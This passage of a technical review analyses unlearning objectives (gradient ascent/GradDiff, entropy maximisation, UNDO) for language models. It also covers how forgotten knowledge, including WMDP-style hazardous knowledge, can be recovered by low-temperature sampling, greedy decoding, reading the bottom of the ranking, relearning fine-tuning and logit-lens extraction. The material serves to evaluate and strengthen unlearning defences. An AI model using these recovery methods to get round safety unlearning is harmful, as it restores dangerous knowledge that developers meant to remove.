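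The entropy loss has no such fixed limit. Suppose that two nearly tied tokens hold about 30% each and the other 40% is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000. The entropy is then about 5.4, and one step shrinks the gap between the two tokens by a fraction equal to 1.56 times the step size. Any step size above 0.64 therefore reverses their order. The largest safe step size shrinks as the vocabulary grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The continuous argument still holds, but the practical margin is narrower for the entropy loss, which MaxEnt uses.

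### Four nearly equal tokens

The four-token example shows that the entropy can look right while most of the ranking remains. The last column of this table divides the original logits by 100. The two columns before it show the results of ten training steps of size 1 with each loss. Ranks are in brackets.

| Next token | Before unlearning | Entropy loss, 10 steps | Uniform-target loss, 10 steps | Logits divided by 100 |
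|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.831 (1) | 0.324 (1) | 0.280 (1) | 0.256 (1) |
| Romance | 0.112 (2) | 0.322 (2) | 0.272 (2) | 0.251 (2) |
| Fantasy | 0.041 (3) | 0.267 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.248 (3) |
| Crime | 0.015 (4) | 0.088 (4) | 0.197 (4) | 0.246 (4) |
| Loss on the correct token | 0.19 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

In the last column the entropy is 99.99% of its maximum, and the loss is within about 0.02 of the uniform level of 1.39. Greedy decoding still outputs "Historical" every time, as it did before unlearning. Someone who samples from the same distribution gets "Historical" 25.6% of the time, against 25% by chance, and would need about 80,000 samples to tell that it is more likely than "Romance". Whether the model appears to have forgotten the answer therefore depends on how the user picks the output token.

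Even a service that only allows sampling may not hide the difference. Many services let users set a temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. If the logits have been divided by 100, a user who sets the temperature to 0.01 reverses the division exactly and gets "Historical" 83% of the time again. Training doesn't flatten a distribution as evenly. In the third column of the table, "Historical" and "Romance" are almost tied while "Crime" is still far behind. But a low temperature would still magnify any lead the correct token has left.

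The difference between sampling and greedy decoding is larger for whole answers and full vocabularies. Sampling from a nearly flat distribution over 50,000 tokens produces junk, because each correct token has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being chosen. But if the correct token is slightly ahead at every position, greedy decoding reproduces the entire answer word for word. Greedy decoding also has an advantage over reading an answer from the bottom of a GradDiff model's ranking, because it needs no list of plausible options and, as long as each choice is right, keeps the model in contexts it was trained on during unlearning.

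### Why training stops short of uniform

If training came close enough to a tie, rounding errors would erase the remaining order. Training tends to stop earlier because the gradients of both the uniform-target loss and the entropy loss vanish near the uniform distribution, a weakness that *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* points out. Suppose the correct token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is twice as probable as it would be under the uniform distribution. The gradient pushing its logit down is then 0.00002 for the uniform-target loss, about 0.00003 for the entropy loss, and almost 1 for GradDiff. Near the uniform distribution, each step of size $\eta$ on either of the first two losses shrinks the gap between two logits by a fraction of about $\eta/K$, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. At a step size of 1, halving the gap would take about 35,000 steps.

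Judging by these numbers alone overstates the slowdown in one respect, because the optimiser AdamW rescales gradients and so partly compensates when they are small everywhere. But rescaling doesn't help when a small gradient is combined with larger ones in the same weights. A nearly flat prediction shares its weights with predictions that training has not yet flattened and with the whole retain set, and their gradients can easily outweigh one of 0.00002.

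Lee and colleagues measured a loss for MaxEnt on Korean text that was 0.07 below the uniform level, which is consistent with this. The correct tokens were, on (geometric) average, about 7% more probable than under a uniform distribution. If the remaining differences in probability were unrelated to the text, the average loss would be at or above the uniform level, because any unevenness raises the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens. The output therefore still contained some information about which token came next. This information need not be knowledge of Korean, since a model that favours common tokens would also have a loss slightly below the uniform level.

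Other runs stop much further from uniform. *What Should LLMs Forget* measured how much probability the top few tokens held at the positions that carry the removed knowledge. After unlearning by entropy maximisation, a small set of tokens still held nearly all the probability, as in the original model. We would expect this from a gradient that has little effect on improbable tokens. But the method may also contribute, because it approximates the entropy from the top tokens alone.

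The entropy loss also has a weak gradient at the opposite extreme, where the model is nearly certain of the answer. If $p_y$ is close to 1, then $\log p_y$ and $H$ are both close to zero, and so is the gradient $p_y(\log p_y + H)$. Garber and Tirer prove that the sum of the absolute gradients over all logits is at most a constant times $\varepsilon \log(K/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total probability of all tokens except the top one. They also calculate the gradient on the correct token's logit for a vocabulary of 126,464, assuming that the other tokens share the remaining probability equally. The gradient ascent column in this table shows the value of the earlier formula, $1-p_y$, for the same cases.

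| Probability of the correct token | Gradient ascent | Entropy loss | Uniform-target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.9999 |

The entropy loss has a larger gradient than the uniform-target loss up to a probability of about 0.93, but beyond that it quickly weakens. Its gradient is largest when the remaining probability is shared equally among the alternatives. At a probability of 0.99, equal sharing gives a gradient of 0.16, compared with 0.05 if a single alternative holds the remaining 1%. Once the probability at a position falls from near 1, the distribution flattens fast, since at 0.5 the entropy gradient is about 2.9, against 0.5 for the uniform-target loss. A run can therefore end with some answers almost flat and others hardly changed. As with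 GradDiff, the best-known answers are the slowest to change.

### Memorised positions in masked diffusion models

Garber and Tirer tested the second weak spot on masked diffusion language models. These models start with a fully masked answer and repeatedly predict the masked positions in parallel, revealing some each time, instead of writing from left to right. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had proposed an unlearning method for them in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The method pulls the model's prediction towards a fixed target, which is the original model's prediction when the question is masked. A setting $\tau$ between 0 and 1 controls how flat the target is. At $\tau = 1$ the target is not flattened at all, and at $\tau = 0$ it is uniform, which makes the method exactly the entropy loss.

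Garber and Tirer compared that loss with a reversed version, which swaps target and prediction, under the same settings. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on TOFU and then made it forget 20 authors. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.9 at 92.2% of the 7,211 positions they checked, and above 0.99 at 77.2%. After nine passes over the forget set, those shares fell to 35.5% and 18.8% with the entropy-type loss, and to 8.5% and 0.9% with the reversed loss. A token with more than half of the probability must rank first, so the correct token still ranked first at more than a third of the positions after training with the entropy-type loss.

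These runs used $\tau = 1$, so they don't measure MaxEnt itself. Part of the remaining certainty may come from the target. Training masks only some of the answer's tokens at a time, and the original model can predict the rest from the visible ones, even without the question. But both losses had the same target, so the target can't explain the difference between them. The vanishing gradient explains why the positions moved slowly, but it doesn't explain as well why they stopped. With the entropy-type loss, the share above 0.9 hardly changed after the sixth pass, which Garber and Tirer attribute to the complicated shape of a real model's loss. Their learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps as training goes on, may also have contributed.

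The evidence for the uniform target is thinner. Lee, Jeong and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0$ the average probability of the correct answer fell to 0.000 on both LLaDA and a second model, Dream. This score doesn't establish complete flattening, because the released code computes it as a geometric mean over tokens, which very small values dominate. If a third of the positions were still at 0.95 and the others were at the uniform level, the score would be about 0.0004, which also rounds to 0.000. Garber and Tirer, who could not reproduce all of the original numbers, show two answers from their own runs at $\tau = 0$. Asked about the birthplace of the fictitious author Ji-Yeon Park, the unlearned LLaDA produced a garbled sentence that ended with the correct "Seoul, South Korea". Dream named the right universities, Karachi and Cambridge, amid a string of repeated words. The positions holding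 these answers may have stayed near certainty, or they may have become nearly flat with the correct token still ranked first.

### How real training can reorder the tokens

The derivation shows that the old ranking can survive flattening, but this is not guaranteed, because real training violates every assumption to some degree. *Get Confused Cautiously* reports an experiment in which the order survived only partly. Zhang, Liu and Patras made a GPT-Neo model forget 20 passages it had memorised and 100 it had not, and compared its greedy continuations before and after. With the entropy loss, the continuations of the unmemorised passages stayed much closer to the original than with gradient ascent, as expected from the derivation, but those of the memorised passages changed about as much as with gradient ascent. The similarity score counts matching tokens up to the first mismatch, so one reordered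 position near the beginning is enough to lower it. In their main runs, which trained only a few blocks of weights and stopped early, the true next token still ranked first at 62 to 70% of positions.

Shared weights are probably the most important source of reordering. If training changes only the hidden vector $h$, one step with the uniform-target loss changes the logit of token $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,\Big\langle w_j,\; \sum_k \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big) w_k \Big\rangle$$

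The token vectors $w_j$ break the symmetry, because the size of the push on a token now depends on how probable the other tokens are and how similar they are to it. Suppose "Historical" and "Romance" are tied at 0.3 and the spelling variant "historical" has a probability of 0.1. If the vectors of the two spellings have an inner product of 0.8 and all other pairs are orthogonal, the push on "Historical" is 0.38 and the push on "Romance" is 0.30, so "Historical" falls behind. A correct token with probable near-synonyms is therefore more likely to lose first place than one without them. Modified entropy losses that cover only some tokens, such as that of Zhai and colleagues, also break the symmetry.

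Shared weights can also preserve the order exactly. If the output layer adds no separate constant to each token's logit, shrinking $h$ to a hundredth of its length would divide every logit by 100, as in the last column of the four-token table. But most current models fix the length of $h$ just before the output layer, so training has to turn $h$ towards a direction in which the token vectors hardly differ. The differences between logits then fade at different rates, depending on how the token vectors are arranged, and those that fade slowest determine the final order, so the correct token may or may not rank first.

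Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can reorder tokens even when the logits are free. Two logits may be moving at different speeds when they tie, so they can cross. In the four-token example with the uniform-target loss, a step size of 1 and momentum of 0.9, "Historical" drops to third place after three steps and last after four. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times larger, so this run exceeds the limit of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the effective step is about 1, but the logits still cross before they settle. The effect is strongest while a few tokens hold most of the probability. In a nearly flat vocabulary of 50,000, the pull towards a tie is so weak that momentum no longer causes crossings at these step sizes.

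AdamW adds a different kind of overshoot. Applied to free logits, it would move each one by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Two tokens on opposite sides of the uniform level could then swap ranks once the gap between them was less than about twice that amount. Tokens separated by large gaps would keep their order, while the order among nearly tied tokens would become partly random. Since the correct token often starts far ahead, it might keep its lead until late in training, when small random swaps could remove it.

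When the gaps between logits are small, rounding can erase the ranking. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Adding 20 to all four flattened logits leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 the results, 20.04, 20.02, 20.01 and 20.00, all round to 20. Greedy decoding then prints whichever tied token the software picks, often the one with the lowest number in the vocabulary. The usual 32-bit format keeps the four values distinct, so an answer hidden in one format may be readable in the other. Rounding can also preserve the old ranking, because if the weights themselves are in bfloat16, updates too small to reach the next value are lost and training stops before the distribution is flat.

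The retain term can replace the old order altogether. Training on the other TOFU authors raises the probability of whatever genres they write in, and because the questions are alike, some of this carries over to the question about Carmen Montenegro. Let $s_j$ be the upward push that token $j$ receives in this way, and treat it as constant. The uniform-target loss and the retain term then balance where

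$$p_j = \frac{1}{K} + s_j$$

This balance doesn't depend on where the logits started. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a push of 0.0001 makes a token six times as probable as an equal share, so even weak spillover would dominate the final ranking. The top tokens would be those that training on the retain set pushes up, which is close to what an oracle model would produce. "Historical" would come first only if it was a good guess from the other authors. But a run reaches this balance only if it lasts long enough for the old differences to fade, and the vanishing gradients make that slow. If the run stops earlier, the ranking mixes the effects of the retain set with the original order, and the correct token stays first wherever its old lead is larger than the push towards competing tokens.

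## Controlled experiments on small models and fine-tuned models

These derivations are hard to check on a commercial model because nobody knows exactly what it learned or how it would behave without that knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch, along with an oracle model for each task. They then applied GradDiff and MaxEnt to the same models at a range of learning rates.

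### Two tasks with known oracle models

In the language task, the goal was to make a model forget Korean and keep English. The model follows the design of Google's Gemma 2 and trained on a billion tokens of each language. Its oracle model trained on only the English tokens. In the arithmetic task, a 300-million-parameter model learned the four basic operations from equations and word problems, mixed with English text. Addition and subtraction form the retain set, and multiplication and division form the forget set. The oracle model for this task trained on more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

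Unlearning took 100 training steps for Korean and 10 for arithmetic. For each method, Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates and picked the one with the best balance of forgetting and retention. They scored the language models by average loss on unseen text and the arithmetic models by the share of correct answers.

The uniform level of 12.45 follows from the 256,000-token vocabulary of the Gemma 2 tokenizer, which all of these models use. The language model's size is consistent with this vocabulary, since at 320 numbers per token, the table of token vectors would take up about 82 million of the 100 million parameters. A hidden vector of 320 numbers determines all 256,000 logits, whereas the derivations assume that each logit can vary independently.

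### Where the loss on Korean ended up

The original loss of 3.47 on Korean means that the correct token was, on (geometric) average, about 8,000 times as probable as it would be if all tokens were equally likely. The table gives the same conversion for the losses after unlearning at four of the eight learning rates.

| Learning rate | GradDiff: loss on Korean | GradDiff: probability relative to an equal share | MaxEnt: loss on Korean | MaxEnt: probability relative to an equal share |
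|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 30.6 | 1 / 73 million | 11.33 | 3.1 |
| 0.00002 | 31.6 | 1 / 200 million | 11.70 | 2.1 |
| 0.00004 | 32.9 | 1 / 770 million | 12.17 | 1.3 |
| 0.00008 | 35.1 | 1 / 7 billion | 12.38 | 1.07 |

GradDiff pushed the correct token's probability far below the uniform level at every learning rate, and raising the rate eightfold lowered it by about another factor of 100. MaxEnt left the probability above the uniform level in all eight runs, and each increase in the learning rate closed less of the gap than the one before. Both results fit the derivations.

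The loss on English hardly changed at any of the learning rates, so general damage to the models can't explain these losses. Lee and colleagues also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes the outputs indirectly by pushing the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction. At its lowest learning rate, RMU raised the loss on English from 4.94 to 5.46 and the loss on Korean only to 7.27.

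Even for a single token, such losses restrict the rank only loosely. A token with a loss of 12.38 can have any rank from 1 to about 238,000. A token with a loss of 35.1 can't rank first, but it could rank second if one wrong token held nearly all of the probability and every other wrong token had less than the correct one.

The average loss also hides how loss is distributed across tokens. GradDiff's average of 35.1 would result if a third of the Korean tokens had kept their original average loss and the others had risen to an average of 51. MaxEnt's 12.38 would result if every correct token were 7% more probable than under a uniform distribution, and greedy decoding could then reproduce whole passages of Korean. The same average would result if the model still gave the correct token a probability of almost 1 at about one position in 170 and had a uniform distribution everywhere else, but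 greedy decoding would then get almost everything wrong.

Korean is also an awkward test of the worst-ranked token problem. A model trained only on English has learned that Korean tokens are rare, so it probably also gives many of them less than an equal share of the probability. A loss above 12.45 therefore doesn't by itself distinguish an unlearned model from an oracle model. Since thousands of Korean tokens are correct somewhere in the forget set, GradDiff may lower them as a group. The bottom of the ranking would then show that someone had trained the model against Korean, but not which Korean word came next.

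### Arithmetic and the loss of first place

Arithmetic problems are a better test of the ranking because each has one correct answer. Before unlearning, the model solved 86.75% of the multiplication and division problems and 87.5% of the others. The next table gives the results for six learning rates per method. The two methods needed very different rates, so their rows don't correspond.

| GradDiff: learning rate | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | MaxEnt: learning rate | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
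|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 83.75% | 91.25% | 0.00006 | 12.75% | 86% |
| 0.000007 | 83.25% | 90.75% | 0.00007 | 5.25% | 83% |
| 0.000008 | 1.5% | 81.5% | 0.00008 | 1.75% | 80.75% |
| 0.000009 | 0% | 74% | 0.00009 | 1.25% | 79.5% |
| 0.00002 | 0% | 18.25% | 0.0001 | 3.5% | 81% |
| 0.00003 | 28% | 80.25% | 0.0003 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

For MaxEnt, Lee and colleagues selected a learning rate of 0.00009, and the resulting model solved 1.25% of the multiplication and division problems. If the correct token had stayed at rank 1 throughout each answer, greedy decoding would still have solved about 87%. So MaxEnt changed the original ranking, which is the strongest evidence in the paper against the prediction that it leaves the correct token at rank 1. This inference assumes that the evaluation used greedy decoding. If it sampled answers instead, a flattened distribution would produce wrong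 ones even if the correct token was still at rank 1.

The score also counts an answer as wrong if any part of it is wrong. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the answer to 12 × 13 requires three correct choices in a row. For a two-digit answer, an accuracy of 1.25% would correspond to about 11% per digit, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The correct digit may therefore still have ranked first about as often as it would by chance.

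The retain term is a likely cause. "12 + 7 = 19" and "12 × 7 = 84" have almost the same form, so training on sums probably also makes the digits of sums more likely after a multiplication sign. The derivation for MaxEnt allows for this kind of spillover. Korean and English texts have less in common, so the old order was more likely to survive in the language task. If spillover is the explanation, many of the wrong products should be sums or other numbers that are frequent in the retain set.

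GradDiff's effect changed abruptly between two learning rates. At 0.000007 the model still solved 83.25% of the multiplication and division problems, and at 0.000008 it solved 1.5%. Nearly all the answers fell together, although the derivation predicts that answers the model knew with different confidence should fall at different times. The answers probably depended on something shared, such as the way the model processes a multiplication sign. This is evidence against the prediction that one run would leave some answers at rank 1 and others at the bottom, at least for a skill as uniform as multiplication. We can't say whether MaxEnt has a similar threshold, because even its lowest learning rate removed most of the correct answers.

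The GradDiff sweep is also erratic. When the learning rate increased from 0.00002 to 0.00003, accuracy rose from zero to 28% on the forget set and from 18.25% to 80.25% on the retain set. With only one result per setting, some of the apparent threshold could be due to chance.

An accuracy of exactly zero is weak evidence that GradDiff made the model avoid correct answers. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 questions, and 1.25% would then be five correct guesses. A model that guessed correctly at that rate would score zero on 400 questions less than 1% of the time. But a model that no longer outputs numbers at all would also score zero.

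### Relearning by a model with the right outputs

Losses and accuracies measure a model's outputs, while a relearning test measures how quickly fine-tuning restores the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. That knowledge can remain in the weights without affecting the ranking of outputs, so fast relearning does not prove that the answer could be read from the ranking.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues also trained a second imitator of the oracle model as a control. It started from random weights and also came to match the oracle model's outputs. To test relearning, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. The imitator that had once known Korean learned it fastest at every learning rate, while the randomly initialised one was about as slow as the oracle model. Arithmetic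 gave the same pattern.

The control matters because it rules out the imitation itself as the cause of fast relearning. It also has a consequence for every objective that depends only on outputs. Such an objective has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = F(P_\theta)$$

where $P_\theta$ stands for the model's output distributions on the training text. The two imitators had almost the same $P_\theta$, so any smooth $F$ gives them almost the same score, yet one relearned Korean much faster than the other. Choosing a better target distribution therefore can't guarantee slow relearning. GradDiff and MaxEnt have this form, and so does any replacement that merely moves the correct token to a different rank. The experiment does not show that training on outputs always leaves the knowledge behind, since the randomly initialised imitator trained on the same outputs and was slow to relearn. The difference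 came from the starting weights.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its only logit be $z = uv$, where $v$ represents the stored knowledge and $u$ connects it to the output. Suppose unlearning sets $u$ to zero and leaves $v$ unchanged. The logit is then zero whatever the value of $v$. If fine-tuning pushes the logit upwards with a gradient of size $g$, one step of size $\eta$ raises $u$ to $\eta g v$ and the logit to $\eta g v^2$. That step raises the logit a hundred times as much in a model with $v = 10$ as in one with $v = 1$, although their outputs were identical before fine-tuning.

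Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, derive a more general version. Let $S(\theta)$ be a score for the unwanted ability and $g_a$ the gradient of the attacker's fine-tuning loss. One small step of fine-tuning then changes the score by

$$\Delta S = -\eta\,\langle \nabla S(\theta),\, g_a \rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

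The current value of $S$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so a low score does not limit how fast it can rise. Their experiment used facts the model had never learned, so it measures new learning rather than recovery. They trained a model on 180 of the TOFU authors, applied several unlearning methods to a few facts about each of the other 20, and then fine-tuned it on different facts about the same 20. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer from less of its beginning. Extraction strength on the fine-tuning facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with negative preference optimization and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU.

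### Distillation into a fresh network

If the old weights make relearning fast, replacing them should slow it down. Lee and colleagues tested this with a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They unlearn with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, then train a randomly initialised model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on the original training texts, including the Korean or the multiplication. In both tasks and with all three methods, the new model relearned more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle model.

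The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearned model kept 62% accuracy on the retain set and 6.8% on the forget set. MaxEnt's figures were about 80% and 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the unlearning limits the quality of the distillation that follows. A student can learn only what its teacher's outputs contain, and if those outputs still contain part of the forgotten skill, the student can learn that too.

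Lee and colleagues did not test whether a student would inherit a ranking that reveals the forgotten answer, but their distillation loss suggests how much of it would survive. The gradient on each of the student's logits is proportional to $q_j - p_j$, where $q_j$ is the student's probability for token $j$ and $p_j$ the teacher's. Suppose a GradDiff teacher gives the correct token a probability of $5 \times 10^{-16}$ and a junk token $10^{-9}$. These probabilities differ by only about a billionth, so the loss would barely train the student to copy their order. With a MaxEnt teacher, a lead of 7% over an equal share is a difference of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is also tiny, though its effect could add up if it occurred consistently across many texts. Distillation would therefore probably erase the order at the bottom of the ranking and make the order at the top less exact.

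Its disadvantage is the cost, which is close to that of training the model again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise networks, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model until it regains 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. With more damage, relearning was slower and the repair took more compute. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the extra compute, while in the arithmetic task it improved little until $\alpha$ reached at least 0.55.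 At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. The scale of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the old weights.

Without distillation, GradDiff and MaxEnt balanced forgetting and retention well at first, but fine-tuning quickly restored the forgotten skills. Lee and colleagues compared the methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Two methods designed to resist fine-tuning also became much less effective under the stronger attacks.

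UNDO did less well on a model of realistic size. Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. With $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO slowed relearning, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used to compare methods on the small models, MMLU accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as many tokens as the original training. UNDO's balance of robustness and general ability was similar to that of the competing methods.

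### Training on some facts to recover others

In a relearning test, a model that can answer a question after fine-tuning on the answer may have recovered the knowledge or learned it again. Comparing it with an oracle model can distinguish the two, but only where an oracle model exists. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain does not help with the release date of Pac-Man.

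Their definition of removal resembles the earlier condition for rankings, but applies to the weights. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

for any answer that general knowledge can't supply. A ranking depends only on the weights and the question, so a model that meets this condition can't leak the answer through its ranking either. The reverse does not hold, as the imitator of the oracle model shows.

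Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of facts. Three came from pretraining: the years of historical events, MMLU questions and a filtered version of WMDP. The fourth was a set of randomly generated names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for the unlearning, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 628 of the facts as multiple-choice questions and testing it on another 157. Besides GradDiff and RMU, they tried a method called random incorrect answer, which trains the model on one sentence for each wrong option. For Juan Carlos I, these sentences would give the years 1971, 1973 and 1978 instead of 1975.

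That third method never lowers the correct answer's probability directly, but it creates the same ranking problem as GradDiff. If it worked perfectly, each wrong year would have about a third of the probability and the correct one almost none. Anyone with the list of options could then find the answer by elimination.

GradDiff and RMU lowered accuracy considerably, and training on random incorrect answers lowered it less. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack reversed most of this loss. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same attack, and this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods. It often stayed high even when they unlearned so strongly that general ability suffered. A model that guesses among four options would have a ratio of 33% if the original model answered three quarters of the questions correctly,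 but 88% is much closer to full recovery than to guessing.

The birthdays gave the opposite result for GradDiff and random incorrect answers, with recovery below 35%, while recovery remained high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same attack. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, GradDiff left hardly more usable information about them than there was in the model that had never seen them.

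If the worst-ranked token problem had occurred here, fine-tuning on 628 facts could have taught the model to choose whichever option it used to rank last. That rule would also have worked on the other 157 facts, so the low recovery means that either GradDiff left no such pattern in the multiple-choice format or six passes at low learning rates were too few for the model to learn the rule.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make knowledge acquired that way easier to remove. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about its fictitious authors, so results on it may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on its details. In the first version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack did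 recover the information. They also tested a case where the knowledge was certain to be present, by teaching the birthdays with the second half of the layers frozen and then running GradDiff with the first half frozen. GradDiff lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

Some of the accuracy recovered in tests like this may come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, ran a similar attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the computer security questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. They also found that recovery depended on collateral damage. In 50 runs, the attack usually reversed unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but not unlearning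 that happened before that point. GradDiff and the other standard method they tried each lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point before the loss had risen that much.

By that standard, the setting Lee and colleagues chose for MaxEnt on Korean was too disruptive, because it raised the loss on English by 1.1%. At a quarter of that learning rate, the loss on English rose by only 0.08%, and the loss on Korean still reached 11.70. It is not known whether Korean would have been harder to relearn at the lower rate, but testing this would take little compute.

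In most newer results, fine-tuning reverses unlearning done with these objectives. Huang and colleagues report a WMDP score of 5.21 before unlearning, 1.53 after gradient ascent and 4.88 after relearning. The attack therefore restored 91% of the loss, compared with 95% for negative preference optimization. *BLADE* uses a capped entropy loss that stops short of the uniform distribution, but on TOFU its models evidently still recovered forgotten information after another round of ordinary training on the forget set.

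A model can also recover little because unlearning has ruined its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found this in some of them. Versions with more targeted changes recovered much more, for example 27 percentage points after RMU. GradDiff's tendency to damage models could therefore make it look robust. Methods are also hard to compare if one starts from a lower accuracy than another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) dealt with this by saving a model after every pass, running Deeb and Roger's attack on each, and comparing those with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set before the attack. Accuracy after the attack still differed consistently between the two methods, as one would expect if a model's outputs don't determine how much it relearns.

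### Cross-entropy against entropy

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared negative cross-entropy, the forget loss in GradDiff, with negative entropy, the forget loss in MaxEnt, inside a more elaborate method. MUDMAN repeatedly trains a copy of the model on the forget set and computes the unlearning gradient from that copy, to reach knowledge that earlier steps switched off but did not remove. It then applies this gradient only to weights where the retain-set gradient has the same sign.

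Neither negative cross-entropy nor negative entropy was better throughout. Negative cross-entropy did best at making three small models forget Python code or molecular biology, as measured by loss on the forget set after relearning. Negative entropy did best when the measure was accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, also after relearning. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference, because negative cross-entropy directly raises the loss used in the first test. Accuracy depends on which option ranks first, so lowering the probability of an option that already ranks low from one in a million to one in a billion has no effect on it.

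To avoid the squeezing effect, Sondej and colleagues also tried lowering the correct token's logit relative to the average of all logits. This sometimes worked better than either standard loss, but not reliably across datasets.

In their later work on Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang lowered the correct token's logit directly and stopped once it reached zero. This was more effective than negative cross-entropy or negative entropy at preventing the model from producing the dangerous answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer is often just a letter, and training on sentences does not lower that letter's logit. The letter labelling an answer can then still rank first even when the words of the answer rank low in a sentence.

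## Extraction tests that search both ends of the ranking

Extraction tests search a model's existing rankings without changing its weights, so they test the predictions for MaxEnt and GradDiff more directly than relearning tests do. Most published extraction tests search only the top of the ranking, where they could find an answer that MaxEnt left slightly ahead but not one that GradDiff pushed to the bottom.

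### When an answer counts as leaked

Patil and colleagues, who introduced the entropy objective as a defence, also proposed a standard for judging deletion. They draw a candidate set of $B$ possible answers from the model, and deletion fails if the true answer is among them. For $N$ questions with answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the success rate of an attack is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

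They justify the standard with three situations. In the first, an attacker can check guesses, as with a password, and needs only to be right within $B$ attempts. In the second, the attacker acts on every candidate at once, for instance by harassing someone at each email address on the list. In the third, a regulator or the person the data describes already knows the answer and objects to any method that reliably puts it on a short list. Earlier work had mostly counted an attack as successful only if its single best guess was right.

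If the candidates are the $B$ most probable tokens, this standard becomes a threshold on rank. With $B = 20$, an answer that has dropped from rank 1 to rank 15 has still leaked, although greedy decoding no longer prints it. The definition doesn't require the candidates to come from the top, so the 20 least probable tokens would be an equally valid set. Repeated sampling is another way to collect candidates. *Leak@k* (2025) tests unlearned models this way, and includes an example in which drawing the first sensitive token makes the next ones much more probable.

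The standard does not include a comparison with an oracle model, so some successes may be good guesses. For example, 20 sensible guesses at the language someone grew up speaking will often include the right one.

### Reading a ranking from inside the model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running hidden vector. Only the last vector produces the output. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the final step to the earlier vectors as well:

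$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden vector after layer $\ell$, and $U$ is the matrix that turns hidden vectors into logits. Applying $U$ to each layer's hidden vector gives that layer its own ranking of the whole vocabulary. Patil and colleagues often found a deleted answer among the top tokens of the middle layers, although it had disappeared by the last layer.

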